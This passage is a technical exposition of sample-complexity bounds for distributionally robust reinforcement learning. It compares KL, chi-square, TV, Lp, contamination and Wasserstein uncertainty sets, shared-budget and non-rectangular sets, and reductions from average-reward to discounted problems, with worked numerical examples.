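| 2 | 759 | 493 |
| 2.9 | 1,837 | 1,351 |
| 3.0 and above | about 20 samples per pair, for any epsilon | about 20 samples per pair, for any epsilon |

At sigma = 0.01, the term with p-min contributes 1.5 of the 11.5 and the horizon term contributes 10. At sigma = 0.25, they contribute 21 and 50. When p-min is at least 1 - gamma, the horizon term determines the rate, and the bounds match if sigma is at most (1 - gamma)^2 or at least 1. Between those values, the bounds differ by at most a factor of 1/√(1 - gamma), the same gap as for chi-square.

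The KL and chi-square rates are the same up to sigma = 1. Beyond that, the KL sample size grows as e^sigma and the chi-square sample size only as sigma, but the two radii are measured in different divergences. A chi-square ball of radius c lies inside the KL ball of radius log(1 + c), and for that KL radius e^sigma equals 1 + c. The smallest KL ball guaranteed to contain a large chi-square ball therefore requires about as many samples as the chi-square ball itself.

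These rates omit constants. The proof for sigma above 1 has a leading factor of 9,216, and Wang and colleagues ran no simulations to check how many samples typical problems need.

### Two hard problems for KL

The lower bound rests on two constructions, each with two actions that too few samples cannot tell apart. One has the same layout as the hard problem for TV, with a state 1 that pays 1 forever and an unrewarded state 0 that the process tries to leave. The better action stays in state 0 with probability

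p = gamma × exp(-sigma/gamma),

and the worse action stays slightly more often. A KL adversary could make staying certain if its nominal probability were e^(-sigma) or more. Since p is just below that, the adversary can almost trap the process, but not completely.

With gamma = 0.99 and sigma = 1, p is 0.361, and the adversary cuts the chance of leaving from 0.64 to 0.0027. The robust value of state 0 is 21, compared with 98 in the simulator. An error of 0.0004 in p changes the robust value by 1, so estimating the robust value to within 1 takes about 1.6 million samples, while an ordinary learner needs one or two.

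The fourth power arises because the learner's samples come from P0 rather than from the worst-case model. In the hard problems for ordinary learning, the uncertain event has probability of order 1 - gamma, so its samples have low variance and the learner can estimate that probability precisely. Here the worst-case probability of leaving is of that order or smaller, but staying and leaving are both common under P0, so the samples have high variance. The factor e^sigma appears because staying has a nominal probability of about e^(-sigma), and the learner has to estimate that probability to within a given percentage, which takes more samples the rarer the event is.

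The theorem applies only to small errors, up to about 0.02 at these settings, and omits a squared logarithm that equals about 40. Its construction also determines p-min, which equals p when sigma is at least 1. Getting a different p-min requires a small addition, such as an unreachable state with one transition of the desired probability. For p-min = 0.05 and gamma = 0.99, this addition works for radii between about 0.04 and 2.96.

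The other construction shows why p-min matters. The learner makes a single decision. The better action leads with probability p-min to a state that pays nothing forever, and otherwise to a state that pays 1 forever. The worse action fails slightly more often, by a difference d. Detecting the difference takes about p-min/d^2 samples. Leaving out logarithms, the KL adversary magnifies it by a factor of sigma/p-min, and the wrong choice costs the magnified difference times 1/(1 - gamma). For a loss of epsilon, d must be of order p-min × (1 - gamma) × epsilon/sigma, so the learner needs about

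sigma^2 / (p-min × (1 - gamma)^2 × epsilon^2)

samples. The horizon enters only as a square because the decision is never repeated.

The next table applies this to a single action with gamma = 0.99 and a radius of 1. It gives the highest failure probability each adversary can reach and the number of samples needed to reduce the standard error of the action's value to 1.

| Failure probability in simulator | Worst case, chi-square | Samples, chi-square | Worst case, KL | Samples, KL | Samples, ordinary learning |
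|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 4,400 | 0.56 | 5,300 | 470 |
| 0.001 | 0.033 | 2,800 | 0.22 | 14,900 | 10 |
| 0.00001 | 0.003 | 2,500 | 0.12 | 152,000 | 1 |

Rare failures hardly matter in non-robust learning, but in robust learning the adversary magnifies the error in estimating their probabilities. A chi-square adversary magnifies the error in a small probability x by a factor of order 1/√x. This cancels the √x in the sampling error, so the required number of samples levels off as x shrinks. A KL adversary magnifies the error by a factor of order 1/x, up to logarithms, so the required number keeps growing. The KL rate therefore depends on p-min, unlike the chi-square rate.

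### The worst-path threshold

From a KL radius of log(1/p-min), where the adversary can make any possible next state certain, the robust backup becomes

r(s,a) + gamma × (lowest V among the next states that P0 allows).

Researchers call this worst-path reinforcement learning, because the policy maximises the reward along the worst path that can occur. Wang and colleagues combine this reduction with a 2025 result by Deng, Khan and Zou, which puts the sample complexity at S A / p-min, up to logarithmic factors, and shows that no method can do better.

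The permitted error epsilon does not appear in this rate because the robust problem now depends only on which next states are possible, and a learner who has seen each of them at least once knows the problem exactly. With 100 states, 10 actions and p-min = 0.05, each state-action pair has at most 20 possible next states, so there are at most 20,000 possible transitions in total. The chance of missing a particular one in N samples of its pair is at most 0.95^N, so 252 samples per pair reveal all of them with 95 per cent probability. At least about 1/p-min samples are necessary, because an action that never fails and one that fails with probability p-min produce the same data until the first failure.

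For epsilon = 1, the upper bound without constants falls from 1.8 billion samples per pair at sigma = 2.9, just below the threshold, to 20 at sigma = 3.0. For a fixed problem and a fixed error, however, the number of samples needed does not jump. In the two-state problem above, with p = 0.361, the adversary can trap the process completely from a radius of 1.020. The robust value of state 0 falls from 21 at sigma = 1 to about 1 at sigma = 1.019, and then to 0. A learner who accepts an error of 1 therefore needs no samples from sigma = 1.019 onwards, since every policy is good enough. The three-state construction behaves similarly, because the largest epsilon for which its proof works shrinks to zero as sigma approaches the threshold.

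The plug-in method needs a slightly larger radius because its set is centred on estimated probabilities. If the estimate for the worst next state is too low, the adversary in the estimated problem can't quite make that state certain. Wang and colleagues allow for estimates up to a quarter too low, so they prove the low sample requirement for this method only at radii of at least log(4/(3 × p-min)), which is 3.28 in the example. At radii between 3.00 and 3.28, a learner who knows p-min can ignore the estimated probabilities and take the lowest value among the next states it has observed.

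Few modellers would deliberately choose a radius this large. For the factory machine that fails with probability 0.2 when run all day and 0.1 when maintained, the threshold is log 10, or about 2.3. At any larger radius, the machine breaks on the first day under either policy in the worst case, so the robust policy is to run it all day and collect 1 rather than maintain it and collect 0.7. The learner needs few samples because the difference between the two failure probabilities no longer affects the answer.

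Chi-square sets have a similar threshold at sigma = 1/p-min - 1, which is 19 for p-min = 0.05. This is consistent with a sample size that keeps rising with sigma, because the chi-square theorem covers every possible P0, including those with a p-min far too small for sigma to reach the threshold.

### What remains open when some transitions are rare

A simulator with many possible outcomes can easily have a p-min far below 1 - gamma, which makes the KL bounds much less precise. The next table gives the upper bound for gamma = 0.99 as a multiple of the ordinary rate.

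| Sigma | p-min = 0.05 | p-min = 0.001 | p-min = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2,002 |
| 0.01 | 11.5 | 211 | 20,011 |
| 0.25 | 71 | 1,051 | 100,051 |

The lower bound changes little across the three columns. At sigma = 0.01 it stays at the ordinary rate, and at sigma = 0.25 it rises only from 26 to 63. Even this rise depends on ignoring logarithmic terms, which in the three-state construction amount to a factor of more than 100,000 when p-min is 0.00001.

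Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that the ratio between the bounds is at most the larger of 1/(1 - gamma) and (1 - gamma)/p-min, which is 1,000 for the last column. But their breakdown by radius gives a larger ratio for sigma just below 1 - gamma, √sigma/p-min, or about 10,000. Above sigma = 1, the ratio is at most about 1/(1 - gamma), or 100.

A direct calculation suggests that the number of samples needed at small radii lies between the bounds. At a KL radius of 0.01, the machine that fails with probability 0.00001 needs about 750,000 samples for a standard error of 1. That is seven times as many as ordinary learning needs on the machine of this kind that is hardest for it, but far less than 20,000 times as many. A modeller with rare transitions should therefore treat the upper bound as a guarantee, not as a forecast of the samples needed. The guarantee also requires a value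 for p-min, which cannot be found from samples alone because next states with a probability well below 1/N will usually be missing from the data.

### The three distances side by side

Equal radii do not represent equal amounts of uncertainty, so it is fairer to compare nested sets. The chi-square ball of radius 0.1 lies inside the KL ball of radius 0.095, which lies inside the TV ball of radius 0.22. With gamma = 0.99 and p-min = 0.05, the chi-square and KL balls each require roughly ten times the ordinary number of samples or more, while the TV ball requires about a twentieth of the ordinary number. Protecting against more models can therefore take fewer samples. However, the TV policy also protects against transitions that may be impossible, and it may not be close to the best policy for either of the smaller sets.

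In the table below, H is the effective horizon 1/(1 - gamma). The first two rows omit constants and logarithms and are in units of S A / epsilon^2. The rows for particular radii use gamma = 0.99 and, for KL, p-min = 0.05. They give the range from the lower bound to the upper bound as multiples of the ordinary rate H^3.

| | TV | Chi-square | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough samples | H^2 × min{H, 1/sigma} | H^3 + H^4 × max{√sigma, sigma} | Sigma up to 1: H^3 × min{exp(2 sigma/p-min), 1 + 2√sigma/p-min, 2/p-min} + H^4 × √sigma. From 1 to log(1/p-min): H^3/p-min + H^4 × e^sigma |
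| Necessary samples | The same | H^3 + H^4 × sigma | Sigma below 1/H: H^3. From 1/H to log(1/p-min): max{H^3, H^4 × sigma e^sigma, H^2 × sigma^2/p-min} |
| Radii where the bounds match | All, up to a constant below 1 | Up to 1/H^2, and from 1 | Up to min{1/H^2, p-min}; from 1 if p-min is at least 1/H; from log(1/p-min) |
| Sigma = 0.0001 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Sigma = 0.01 | 1 | 2 to 11 | 1 to 12 |
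| Sigma = 0.25 | 0.04 | 26 to 51 | 26 to 71 |
| Radius at which the adversary can always force the worst next state | 1, including states P0 rules out | 1/p-min - 1, within the support | log(1/p-min), within the support; the total cost is then S A / p-min for any epsilon |

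## Sets that couple actions, and other distances

In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary picks the worst transitions for each action separately. This gives the adversary too much freedom when a single source of error affects every action. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Si, 2025) gives the example of a shop that reorders stock. Customer demand does not depend on how much the shop orders, but an (s,a)-rectangular adversary can combine large orders with low demand and small orders with high demand.

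An s-rectangular set can rule this out because it constrains the transitions of all actions in a state jointly. For example, it may require the same demand distribution for every order, or limit the total error across all orders. The adversary can still choose a different demand distribution for each stock level, which is unrealistic.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

The factory machine example has only one state with a choice of actions. As before, running the machine earns 1 with a failure probability of 0.2, and maintaining it earns 0.7 with a failure probability of 0.1. Suppose the simulator may be wrong about either action or both, but the two errors add up to at most 0.2 in TV distance.

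If the operator always runs the machine, the adversary spends the whole budget on that action. The failure probability rises to 0.4 and the robust value is 2.17. Always maintaining gives 1.89. But suppose the operator tosses a fair coin each morning. The adversary knows the policy but has to fix the model before the coin lands, so the operator takes the worsened action only half the time. The average failure probability is then 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25, and the robust value is

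V = 0.85 / (1 - 0.9 × 0.75) = 2.62.

No other probability of running the machine does better. Running and maintaining on alternate days, starting with a day of running, guarantees only 2.45.

| Uncertainty set | Best policy | Robust value |
|---|---|---|
| Error of up to 0.1 for each action | Always run | 2.70 |
| Errors of up to 0.2 in total | Run or maintain with equal probability | 2.62 |
| Error of up to 0.2 for each action | Always run | 2.17 |

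Each set in the table contains the one above it. Whether a shared budget is more or less pessimistic than separate ones therefore depends on the radii. Randomising does not help against an (s,a)-rectangular adversary, because the adversary can make every action as bad as possible at once.

The Bellman equation for an s-rectangular set is

V(s) = max over action probabilities of [ min over models allowed in s of the average of r(s,a) + gamma × (expected next V) ].

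Clavier, Le Pennec and Geist derive a dual formula for the inner minimum when the budget is an Lp distance. Unless the adversary runs out of probability to take away, the loss in expected next value is the product of the radius, a norm of the action probabilities, and a measure of how widely V varies. In the machine example, the norm is the larger of the two action probabilities, which is smallest when both are one half, so a shared budget penalizes relying too heavily on one action.

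A policy without memory is enough if the set of models for each state is convex, as *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes. In Grand-Clément's earlier example, the adversary chooses which of two actions leads to the good state. The set is s-rectangular but not convex, because it contains only two models, and memory raises the robust value from 2.37 to 4.29. If the set also includes all mixtures of the two models, the adversary can make both actions lead to the good state half the time, and no policy can get more than 2.37.

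Randomised policies have practical drawbacks. Grand-Clément points out that they can be hard to explain, for instance when the actions are medical treatments. The best probabilities can also be irrational even when all the inputs are whole numbers or simple fractions. In one example with gamma = 1/2, the best policy takes the first action with probability √3 - 1, or about 0.73.

### Sample size for shared divergence budgets

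Li and colleagues study sets that limit the sum of the divergences over a state's A actions to A × sigma. The divergence can be KL or any member of a family that includes half the chi-square. These sets contain the (s,a)-rectangular set of radius sigma. They do not require demand to be the same for every order, so they only partly capture the inventory example.

The paper's headline rate is S A / ((1 - gamma)^4 epsilon^2), but this leaves out the dependence on p-min. The full theorem says that the plug-in method finds an epsilon-optimal robust policy with probability at least 1 - delta if the number of samples per state-action pair is at least

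N = 324 × log(4 S^2 A / delta) / ( p-min × (1 - gamma)^4 × epsilon^2 ),

and also at least 12 × log(4 S^2 A / delta) / p-min. It holds for every positive radius and every gamma, and it allows rewards that depend on the next state, as sales do in the inventory example.

With 100 states, 10 actions, gamma = 0.99, p-min = 0.05 and epsilon = 1, the theorem requires about 10^13 samples per pair for 95 per cent confidence. Dropping the constant and logarithm gives the 2 × 10^9 in the earlier table of KL bounds. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) gave the previous bound, which had factors of S^2 A^2, 1/p-min^2 and 1/sigma^2. For KL at sigma = 0.25, that bound requires 6 × 10^14 samples per pair, also without constants.

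Randomised policies were the main difficulty. Yang and colleagues bounded the error on a grid that covers all of them, and since a policy consists of SA probabilities, the logarithm of the grid's size grows with SA. Li and colleagues avoid the grid by bounding the relative error of every estimated transition probability. With N samples, the largest relative error is about 1/√(N × p-min), because the rarest transitions are the hardest to estimate. They show that the error of a backup is at most a constant times this relative error times the largest value. The bound holds for all policies and all lists of values at once, and has no extra factor of A because the action probabilities add up to one. Values can reach 1/(1 - gamma), and errors accumulate over the horizon, which gives

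epsilon = 1 / ( (1 - gamma)^2 × √(N × p-min) )

and hence the rate.

The argument is simple but loses precision in two ways. It does not use the limit on total variance, so the bound stays at the fourth power of the horizon even as sigma approaches 0, where the ordinary rate has the third. It also brings p-min into the chi-square bound, although the (s,a)-rectangular chi-square rate does not depend on p-min. Li and colleagues justify p-min by citing examples in which learning becomes arbitrarily slow without a lower limit on it, but these concern KL and divergences close to KL. The dependence on S, A and epsilon is optimal, while the right powers of the horizon and p-min for shared budgets remain open. (Lu and colleagues give guarantees for s-rectangular sets under average reward.)

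### Lp distances

An Lp distance raises each difference in probability to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. L1 is twice the TV distance, L2 is the Euclidean distance, and L-infinity is the largest single difference. Clavier, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Lp Norms*, prove that for (s,a)-rectangular sets and small enough epsilon, the sample complexity is

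S A / ( (1 - gamma)^2 × max{1 - gamma, sigma} × epsilon^2 ),

with a matching lower bound. This is the rate that Shi and colleagues found for TV, so robust learning is again easier than ordinary learning once sigma exceeds 1 - gamma. For weighted norms, a constant that depends on the weights multiplies sigma.

The reason is also the same as for TV. Moving a fraction t of all probability to the lowest-valued state changes a distribution by at most 2t in any Lp distance. The adversary can therefore send the process to that state with probability at least sigma/2 at every step, which limits how much state values can differ.

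Equal radii under different distances can still describe very different sets. Suppose the simulator gives each of 100 next states a probability of 0.01, and an alternative model doubles half of these probabilities and sets the rest to zero. The alternative is at distance 0.5 in TV, 0.1 in L2 and 0.01 in L-infinity. A seemingly small L2 radius can therefore allow drastic changes to the distribution when there are many possible next states.

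The condition on epsilon is demanding for norms other than L1. The upper bound has a second term, which for L2 can be as large as

S^2 A / ( (1 - gamma)^2 × epsilon ).

This term, which the TV bound lacks, is negligible only if epsilon is below about max{1 - gamma, sigma}/S, which is 0.001 for 100 states, gamma = 0.99 and sigma = 0.1. At epsilon = 1, the first term gives 100,000 samples per pair and the second gives 1,000,000, so the theorem no longer guarantees that robust learning needs fewer samples than ordinary learning.

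For s-rectangular sets, Clavier and colleagues scale the shared radius to sigma × A^(1/p), so that each action can have an error of sigma at the same time. Their upper bound is never higher than in the (s,a)-rectangular case, and it is lower if both the best and the learned policy concentrate on a few actions in every state. If both are deterministic, the bound becomes

S A / ( (1 - gamma)^2 × max{1 - gamma, sigma × A^(1/p)} × epsilon^2 ).

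For example, with 10 actions, an L1 radius of 0.01 per action and gamma = 0.99, the number of samples required per state-action pair falls from 1,000,000 to 100,000. The adversary can apply the whole budget of 0.1 to the one action the policy takes, which is equivalent to an (s,a)-rectangular set with a radius ten times larger. If both policies give every action equal probability, there is no reduction. A modeller cannot rely on the lower figure, because it depends on policies that are not yet known.

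Clavier and colleagues also prove a lower bound for s-rectangular sets, but only for L-infinity. With this norm, the largest difference across all actions is at most sigma exactly when the largest difference for each action is at most sigma. The actions therefore don't share a budget, and the set is also (s,a)-rectangular. The lower bound doesn't settle whether coupling the actions changes the number of samples needed.

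### R-contamination and Wasserstein sets

For R-contamination, Wang and colleagues cite an upper bound of S A / ((1 - gamma)^5 epsilon^2). The link to a smaller discount factor, g = gamma × (1 - R), gives a much lower one. Let W be a policy's ordinary value under g. Solving the robust Bellman equation for that policy gives

robust value(s) = W(s) + (gamma × R / (1 - gamma)) × min W.

If W is within e of its best possible value in every state, the robust value is therefore within e × (1 - g)/(1 - gamma) of the best. Setting this equal to epsilon and using the ordinary rate with discount factor g gives

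S A / ( (1 - gamma)^2 × (1 - gamma + gamma × R) × epsilon^2 ).

This rate matches the TV rate with sigma = R, up to a constant. For gamma = 0.99, R = 0.1 and epsilon = 1, it is about 92,000 samples per pair instead of 10^10.

Some problems have a fail state, which the process never leaves and where it earns nothing. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) assumes such a state for contamination sets. The lowest value is then always 0, so the second term in the robust value disappears, leaving an ordinary problem with a shorter horizon. In the example, the rate falls to about 770 samples per pair.

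Less is known about Wasserstein sets. Xu and colleagues proved the first sample bound for them, which grows as S A H^5, for problems with a fixed number of steps H. Ramani treats continuous state spaces. If the random disturbance has m ≥ 3 dimensions, the number of samples can grow as the inverse error to the power m, so with m = 5, halving the error can take 32 times as many samples. However, that result is for learning the best policy for the sampled system itself, with a radius that shrinks as data accumulate.

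With finitely many states and a fixed radius, the dimension should not matter. By a standard duality formula, the Wasserstein worst case is the maximum over lambda ≥ 0 of

E[ min over s' of (V(s') + lambda × distance(s, s')) ] - lambda × sigma,

where s is the next state drawn from the simulator. The quantity inside the expectation always lies between the lowest value and V(s), so the learner only has to estimate averages of bounded quantities, as with TV. The usual argument for accumulating errors then shows that about S A / ((1 - gamma)^4 epsilon^2) samples are enough to estimate the best robust value. The TV argument for a lower power of the horizon does not carry over directly. It relies on the next-state value having a similar variance in the simulator and in the worst case, but a Wasserstein adversary can change that variance a lot at little cost if neighbouring states have very different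 values.

### Without rectangularity

The sample bounds above rely on the robust Bellman equation, so they do not apply if the uncertainty set links the transitions of different states. The learning goal, a single policy that is best for every starting distribution, may not even exist. Grand-Clément gives an example in which the same unknown number p governs two states, with the worst p being 0 in one and 1 in the other. If the process is certain to start in the first state, the best policy takes the safe action there and has a robust value of 0. If it starts in either state with equal probability, no value of p is worst for both states, and the best policy randomises in the first state for a robust value of 0.25. That policy's robust value is only -0.5 when the process is certain to start in the first state.

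If the set is closed and bounded, an optimal policy still exists for any given starting distribution, although it may depend on history. A nearly optimal policy needs memory only for a limited time, because discounting makes later rewards negligible. With gamma = 0.9 and epsilon = 0.1, this time is 44 steps.

The main difficulty is computation, since even evaluating one policy can be NP-hard. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a proof of this by Wiesemann and colleagues for general convex sets bounded by linear constraints. The proof does not cover (s,a)-rectangular, s-rectangular or r-rectangular sets. In an r-rectangular set, every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of a few uncertain distributions that vary independently. Uncertain rewards can make the problem hard even when the transitions are rectangular. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust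 MDPs* (2026) proves that when the adversary also chooses from a list of cost functions that link the states, finding an epsilon-optimal policy is NP-hard for any epsilon below gamma^2/(2 × (2 - gamma)), which is about 0.37 at gamma = 0.9.

These results concern the hardest sets, and particular sets may be easier. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the general hardness proof does not cover sets with a single Lp budget for the whole model. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) gives a method that is guaranteed to find a global optimum, though not necessarily quickly. Such sets also appeal to statisticians because, according to the same paper, certain non-rectangular KL sets give the best possible trade-off between the performance predicted for a policy from the data and the risk that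 its real performance is lower.

A modeller can use rectangular sets to bound the optimal robust value for a coupled set. The optimal robust value for any rectangular set that contains the coupled set is a lower bound, and the value for any rectangular set inside it is an upper bound. For the machine with a shared budget, these bounds are 2.17 and 2.70, and the true optimum is 2.62. The lower bound can be uninformative, as in the example with good and bad states, where it is 0.

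## Average reward: when the problem is well posed and how to reduce it to a discounted one

Discounting makes rewards in the distant future almost worthless. This suits some problems, but a warehouse or a power grid runs for years, and its operators usually care about performance per day. Under the average-reward criterion, a policy's value is its expected reward per step over a very long run:

g = limit, as T grows, of [ expected total reward over T steps ] / T.

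A policy's robust average reward is its lowest average reward over all models in the uncertainty set. The learning goal is otherwise unchanged.

Without a discount factor, the robust backup is no longer a contraction, and the best average reward may depend on the starting state. Theorists handle the first difficulty by solving a discounted problem with gamma close to 1, and the second by restricting the simulator, the radius or both.

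### The bias function and the Bellman equation

Suppose a replacement for a scrapped machine now arrives with probability 0.1 each day. As before, running the machine all day earns 1 with a failure probability of 0.2, and maintaining it earns 0.7 with a failure probability of 0.1. The machine works on a third of all days under "always run", for an average reward of 0.33. It works on half of all days under "always maintain", for an average reward of 0.35.

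The machine's starting state doesn't affect the average reward, but it does affect the total. Under "always maintain", starting with a working machine brings 3.5 more in total than starting with a scrapped one. The bias function h records these lasting differences between starting states. Only the differences matter, so one entry of h can be set to zero.

For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the robust average-reward Bellman equation is

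g + h(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + (lowest expected h at the next state, over the distributions allowed for s and a) ].

At a total variation (TV) radius of 0.05, the adversary raises both failure probabilities by 0.05 and halves the chance of a replacement. With h = 0 for a scrapped machine, the equation becomes g = 0.05h and g + h = max(1 + 0.75h, 0.7 + 0.85h). The solution is h = 3.5 and g = 0.175, and maintenance is the better action.

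A solution determines the best average reward a policy can guarantee, because the bias terms h cancel over time. If the learner always takes the maximising action, the expected reward at each step under any allowed model is at least g + h(current state) minus the expected h at the next state. Over T steps, all the h terms cancel except the first and the last, so the expected total is at least T × g minus the span of h, and the long-run average is at least g. Wang and Si (2025), in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, proved that g is also the most any policy can guarantee against an adversary that may change its model over time. A policy whose action comes within e of the maximum in every state loses at most e per step.

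### Why value iteration loses its contraction

In a discounted problem, each backup multiplies the largest error by at most gamma. Without gamma, adding 1 to every entry of V adds 1 to every entry of the backup, so an error shared by all entries never shrinks. The values also grow without limit, because after T rounds they are roughly T × g + h.

One remedy is to track only the differences between the states' values. This works for the machine because each round multiplies the error in the difference by at most 0.8. It fails for a process that alternates between a state with reward 1 and a state with reward 0. Starting from zero, the difference between their values alternates between 0 and 1 and never settles at the correct bias difference of 1/2.

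### Conditions on the chain

A recurrent class is a group of states that the process never leaves once inside and keeps revisiting. States outside every recurrent class are transient, meaning that the process eventually leaves them for good. Four conditions on the decision problem are common:

- **Irreducible:** under every policy, the process can get from any state to any other.
- **Uniformly ergodic:** under every policy, the distribution of the state converges to a single limit, whatever the starting state.
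- **Unichain:** every policy produces exactly one recurrent class, possibly with some transient states.
- **Weakly communicating:** within some core set of states, the learner can get from any state to any other by choosing a suitable policy, and all other states are transient under every policy.

| Example | Irreducible | Uniformly ergodic | Unichain | Weakly communicating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
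| Machine with replacements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Process alternating between two states | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Machine without replacements | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two rooms, learner may stay or move | No | No | No | Yes |
| Two rooms with no door | No | No | No | No |

Weak communication is the least demanding of the four conditions. In an ordinary problem, it guarantees that the best average reward is the same from every starting state, because a learner that starts in a bad state can move to a good one.

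### How an adversary can split the problem

In a robust problem, the condition may hold in the simulator but fail elsewhere in the uncertainty set. Suppose the learner receives a reward of 1 per step in a good room and 0 in a bad room. In the good room, it can stay with certainty or leave. In the bad room, it can only try the door, which opens with probability 0.1 each time. In the simulator, the best average reward is 1 from either room.

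A Kullback-Leibler (KL) adversary cannot add transitions, so it cannot move the learner out of the good room. It can remove the transition from the bad room to the good one if the radius is at least log(1/0.9), or about 0.105. The best robust average reward is then 1 from the good room and 0 from the bad one. At any smaller radius, that transition keeps a positive probability, so the best robust average reward is 1 from both rooms.

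The jump occurs because the long-run average reward is not a continuous function of the transition probabilities. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) gives a minimal example. A state with reward 0 leads with probability x to a state that gives reward 1 forever. The average is 1 for every positive x and 0 for x = 0.

A total-variation (TV) adversary can move the learner out of the good room as well as keep it from entering, so the starting room no longer affects the best robust average reward. That average is 0.5 at a radius of 0.05 and 0 at a radius of 0.1 or more.

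When the answer does depend on the starting state, a single number g is not enough. Wang and Atia replace it with a list g(s) and two linked equations. The adversary and the learner first compare actions by the long-run average they lead to:

g(s) = max over a of [ lowest expected g at the next state ].

Among choices that tie on this criterion, they compare reward plus expected bias, which must equal g(s) + h(s). Both equations are necessary because the one for g alone holds whenever g is the same in every state. Every finite solution gives the best robust average reward from each starting state, but a finite solution may not exist.

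A worst model need not exist either. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) gives an example in which the process starts in a state with reward 0 and can move to one of two absorbing states, with rewards -1 and 0. The adversary chooses the probability x of leaving the start state, and can move the process to the -1 state with probability at most x(1 - x). For positive x, the process ends in the -1 state with probability up to 1 - x, so the worst average reward approaches -1 as x shrinks to 0. At x = 0, the process never leaves the start state and the average is 0, so no model attains -1. A worst model does exist for TV sets, or if every model in the set is unichain.

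For closed and bounded (s,a)-rectangular sets, Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille proved that some deterministic policy without memory is optimal. With s-rectangular sets, an optimal policy may not exist, or may need memory. In the earlier example where the adversary decides once which of two actions leads to the good state, the best policy without memory averages a reward of 0.25 per step, while a policy with memory can average 0.5. The Bellman equation gives 0.25, which is correct only if the adversary can change its decision at every visit.

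### When a single average is guaranteed

Wang and Si proved that the equation with a single g has a solution exactly when the span of the best discounted robust value stays bounded as gamma approaches 1. In the locked-door example, the good room is worth 1/(1 - gamma) and the bad room 0, so the span grows without limit and no solution exists.

For closed and bounded (s,a)-rectangular sets, they showed that weak communication on one side is enough. This means that either the learner can move the process around a core set of states whatever model the adversary fixes, or the adversary can do so whatever policy the learner fixes, and that the remaining states are transient. The locked-door example satisfies neither version, because the learner can't leave the bad room and the adversary can't remove a learner that stays in the good one.

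Any TV, Lp or Wasserstein ball with a positive radius satisfies the condition on the adversary's side, since it contains models in which every transition is possible. An uncertainty set around a simulator that is irreducible under every policy also satisfies it, for any distance and radius, because the set contains the simulator.

### The reduction, step by step

The lack of a contraction remains even when a solution exists. The usual way around it is to solve a discounted problem:

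1. Choose a discount factor gamma close to 1.
2. Solve the discounted robust problem for this gamma with the plug-in method.
3. Keep the resulting policy, and use (1 - gamma) × V as the estimate of the best robust average reward.

To see why this works, let H be the span of h, and shift h so that its smallest entry is 0. Lu and colleagues extend an argument of Wang and Si to show that the best discounted robust value V satisfies

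g/(1 - gamma) + h(s) - H ≤ V(s) ≤ g/(1 - gamma) + h(s).

To prove the upper bound, we apply one discounted backup to the function g/(1 - gamma) + h. The constant becomes gamma × g/(1 - gamma), and the remaining terms are at most g + h(s) by the average-reward equation. The total is therefore at most g/(1 - gamma) + h(s), so repeated backups never raise the function. Since they converge to V, V is at most g/(1 - gamma) + h. The lower bound follows in the same way.

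Since h lies between 0 and H, the rescaled value (1 - gamma) × V is within (1 - gamma) × H of g in every state. The span of V is at most 2H, no matter how close gamma is to 1. For the machine with a TV radius of 0.05 and gamma = 0.99, the rescaled values are 0.200 when the machine works and 0.167 when it is scrapped, compared with g = 0.175.

### Choosing gamma

If gamma is too small, the discounted problem can have a different optimal policy from the average-reward problem. For the machine, the robust policy at gamma = 0.9 is to run it every day, which gives a robust average reward of 0.167 instead of the optimal 0.175. Maintenance becomes the better action only above gamma = 0.968.

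*Beyond discounted returns* shows that for (s,a)-rectangular sets based on the common distances, some policy stays optimal for all gamma sufficiently close to 1 and also has the best average reward. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) introduces the term "Blackwell discount factor" for such a threshold on gamma and gives an upper bound on it. If the model is known, one could solve the discounted problem with a gamma above this bound to find a policy that is exactly optimal for average reward.

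With an estimated model, a gamma very close to 1 costs samples as well as computation. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* sets

gamma = 1 - epsilon/(3H),

with H taken as at least 1, so the effective horizon is 3H/epsilon. An error of order H in V is then small enough. Substituting this horizon and this error into the ordinary discounted rate gives (H/epsilon)^3/H^2, or H/epsilon^3 samples per pair, so halving epsilon requires eight times as many samples. According to Chen, Wang and Si, the original analysis of this reduction for ordinary learning, by Jin and Sidford, had the same 1/epsilon^3.

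Later proofs reach 1/epsilon^2 by using the bounded span. As gamma approaches 1, the values grow as 1/(1 - gamma), but most of that growth is common to all states. An error in a transition probability matters only through the differences between next-state values, which stay below 2H.

The formula for gamma requires H, which the learner rarely knows. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* therefore also gives a method that solves the problem for gamma = 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. It computes a lower confidence bound on the robust average of each resulting policy and keeps the policy with the highest bound. A simpler choice, which both Chen, Wang and Si and Lu and colleagues make, depends only on the number of samples per pair:

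gamma = 1 - 1/√N.

This gives a discount factor of 0.99 for 10,000 samples and 0.999 for a million. The discounting error is then of order H/√N, so it shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error.

### Guarantees for uniformly ergodic simulators

Chen, Wang and Si (2025) gave the first finite-sample guarantees for robust average reward. They assume that the simulator is uniformly ergodic and use the minorization time to measure how quickly the starting state stops affecting the current state. Suppose that after m steps, the state distributions from all starting states share a common part with total probability w. Then every m steps, there is probability w that the new state is drawn from this common part, regardless of the starting state. This takes m/w steps on average. The minorization time, t, is the smallest value of m/w over all choices of m, for the policy where that value is largest.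 It is within a constant factor of the more familiar mixing time.

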